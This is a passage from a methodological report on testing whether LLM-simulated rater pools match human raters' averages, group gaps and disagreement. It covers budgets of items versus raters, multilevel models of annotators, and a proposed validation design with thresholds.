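The average rating lies between the two groups' ratings if q is between 0 and 1. In a stricter version, a single value of q must fit every claim on a topic. Suppose men rate one claim 2, women rate it 4 and the average person rates it 3. For another claim, the ratings are 4, 5 and 4.9. The first set of ratings implies a population that is half men and the second implies one that is 10% men, so the two sets can't describe the same population.

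Neumann and colleagues tested 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt on subjects such as abortion and immigration. Only 12 were compatible with the average lying between the groups on at least 80% of claims, and 19 passed the stricter version of the test. The test is easy to fail when simulated men and women nearly agree, because an average of 3.2 fails if the groups are at 3.0 and 3.1. But it needs no human ratings, and a large failure is a good reason not to pay for any.

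They also used claims where it is fairly clear whether men and women should differ. Men and women shouldn't differ about whether an obvious claim like "A circle is round" is harmful, but they should differ on claims about abortion. Seven of the nine models showed a statistically significant gender gap on the obvious claims. The other two, GPT-4 and Mistral Large, showed no significant gap on abortion either. Significance is a poor standard here, because enough repeated runs will make even a tiny gap significant. GPT-4.1's gap on the obvious claims was only 0.12 points, while one version of GPT-3.5 had a gap of 0.72. A developer would do better to decide in advance how large a gap matters.

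A pool can pass the consistency checks and still misrepresent how people answer. If we swapped the answers of simulated men and women, the overall average would still lie between the two groups' averages. The checks also use only each group's mean, so they can't detect a group whose members all answer alike. When Neumann and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on people's average ratings of 40 claims, it passed every comparison with the expected and human gender gaps, but its score on the basic consistency check fell to 19%, from 44% with ordinary persona prompts.

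### More items or more raters

With a budget for 1,000 human ratings, a developer could collect one rating on each of 1,000 replies or 20 ratings on each of 50. For an overall average from N items with K independent ratings each,

variance of the average = V(between items) / N + V(within an item) / (N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so only the first term changes, and it is smallest when each rating goes to a different reply. If the variance is 0.5 between replies and 1 within them, the standard error is 0.04 with 1,000 replies and 0.10 with 50. However, with only one rating per reply, you can't measure how much people disagree about it.

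This helps explain why studies give different advice. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between two models more reproducible. In *Forest vs Tree* (2026), Pandita, Korn and colleagues found that the best balance between items and raters depends on the measure, and that measures sensitive to the full distribution of answers benefit from more raters per item. On every dataset they tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure, almost always with more than 10 raters per item. Someone checking a pool's disagreement should therefore favour more raters per item over more items.

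The formula assumes that ratings are independent, but the same people usually rate many items. Suppose the 400 human ratings in the earlier example came from 10 people who rated 40 replies each. If differences in severity account for 0.3 of the gap's variance of 1.21, the standard error is no longer 0.055 but

√(0.3/10 + 0.91/400) = 0.18

The confidence interval grows from ±0.11 to at least ±0.35, because more ratings from the same 10 people can't average out their severity.

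Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They repeatedly resampled DICES-350 to compare a perfect imitation of the human raters with one that had 20% of its answers randomly altered. When they compared distributions of answers, 1,000 ratings were enough to tell the two apart if they ignored which ratings came from the same person. Tracking each person across conversations raised this to 2,500, with 100 raters per conversation. When they compared only the most common answers, even 50,000 ratings weren't enough.

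A multilevel regression handles multiple ratings from the same person by estimating a separate effect for each person and each item, alongside the effects of group membership. Saakyan and colleagues fitted such models to eight safety datasets. In six of them, a rater's cultural region helped predict ratings after accounting for demographics, though it explained only about 5% of the remaining differences between raters on average.

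They also estimated that about 10% of items in most datasets were considered unsafe by only one broad cultural group. Their rule accepted groups with as few as three ratings of an item. If two groups were both evenly split on a reply, the rule would flag a cultural difference about 22% of the time with three ratings from each. Most of their datasets had many more ratings per item, but three would be far too few for a developer planning a new study.

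### A validation design

The study outlined earlier, in which 400 people choose between the same 60 pairs of new replies, could also test a pool meant for pluralistic reward modeling. For this purpose, the developer should recruit 100 people from each of four groups that the reward model will represent. If each person repeats 12 pairs a week later with the replies in the opposite order, the total is 28,800 choices. These would take 480 hours at a minute each, about the pace in *PERSONAJUDGE*, and cost roughly £4,300 at PRISM's pay rate.

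The developer may use 20 randomly chosen pairs to adjust the prompts. The other 40 stay hidden until the pool is final, and 20 of them should be pairs people disagree about. The safest way to find those 20 is a pilot with different people. Saakyan and colleagues trained a small model to pick out culturally sensitive items, but it scored only 0.72 on a measure where flagging every item would score 0.67.

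Most of these comparisons have no standard thresholds, so the ones below are proposals. The developer should set the thresholds before seeing the results and use equal numbers of human and simulated raters.

| What should match | Comparison on the hidden pairs | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Share choosing each reply | Average error of at most 8 points, against about 4 between two halves of the human sample |
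| Spread | Variance ratio on the contested pairs | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Group differences | Simulated gap divided by human gap, where groups differ most | 0.67 to 1.5, in the right direction |
| Joint structure | Correlation between the human and simulated tables of correlations | At least 80% of the figure for two halves of the human sample |
| Consistency | Share of choices repeated a week later | Within 5 points of the human share |

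With 100 people per group, the gap between two groups on one pair has a standard error of about 7 points, so the largest gaps will be partly due to chance. To avoid this, the developer can use half of each group to find the pairs with the largest gaps and the other half to measure the gaps on those pairs.

To check joint structure, the developer should correlate the ratings of each of the 40 pairs with those of every other pair, which gives 780 correlations. The developer should calculate these both with and without subtracting each group's average, to catch a pool that returns only each group's typical answers. The average size of the correlations should also be close to the human figure, because a pool can reproduce the pattern of human correlations but make them all too strong.

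A pass applies only to the model, prompts and kinds of reply that the developer tested. Longer persona descriptions nearly removed the gender gap in Piot and Parapar's study, so even a change of wording calls for another test on fresh pairs.
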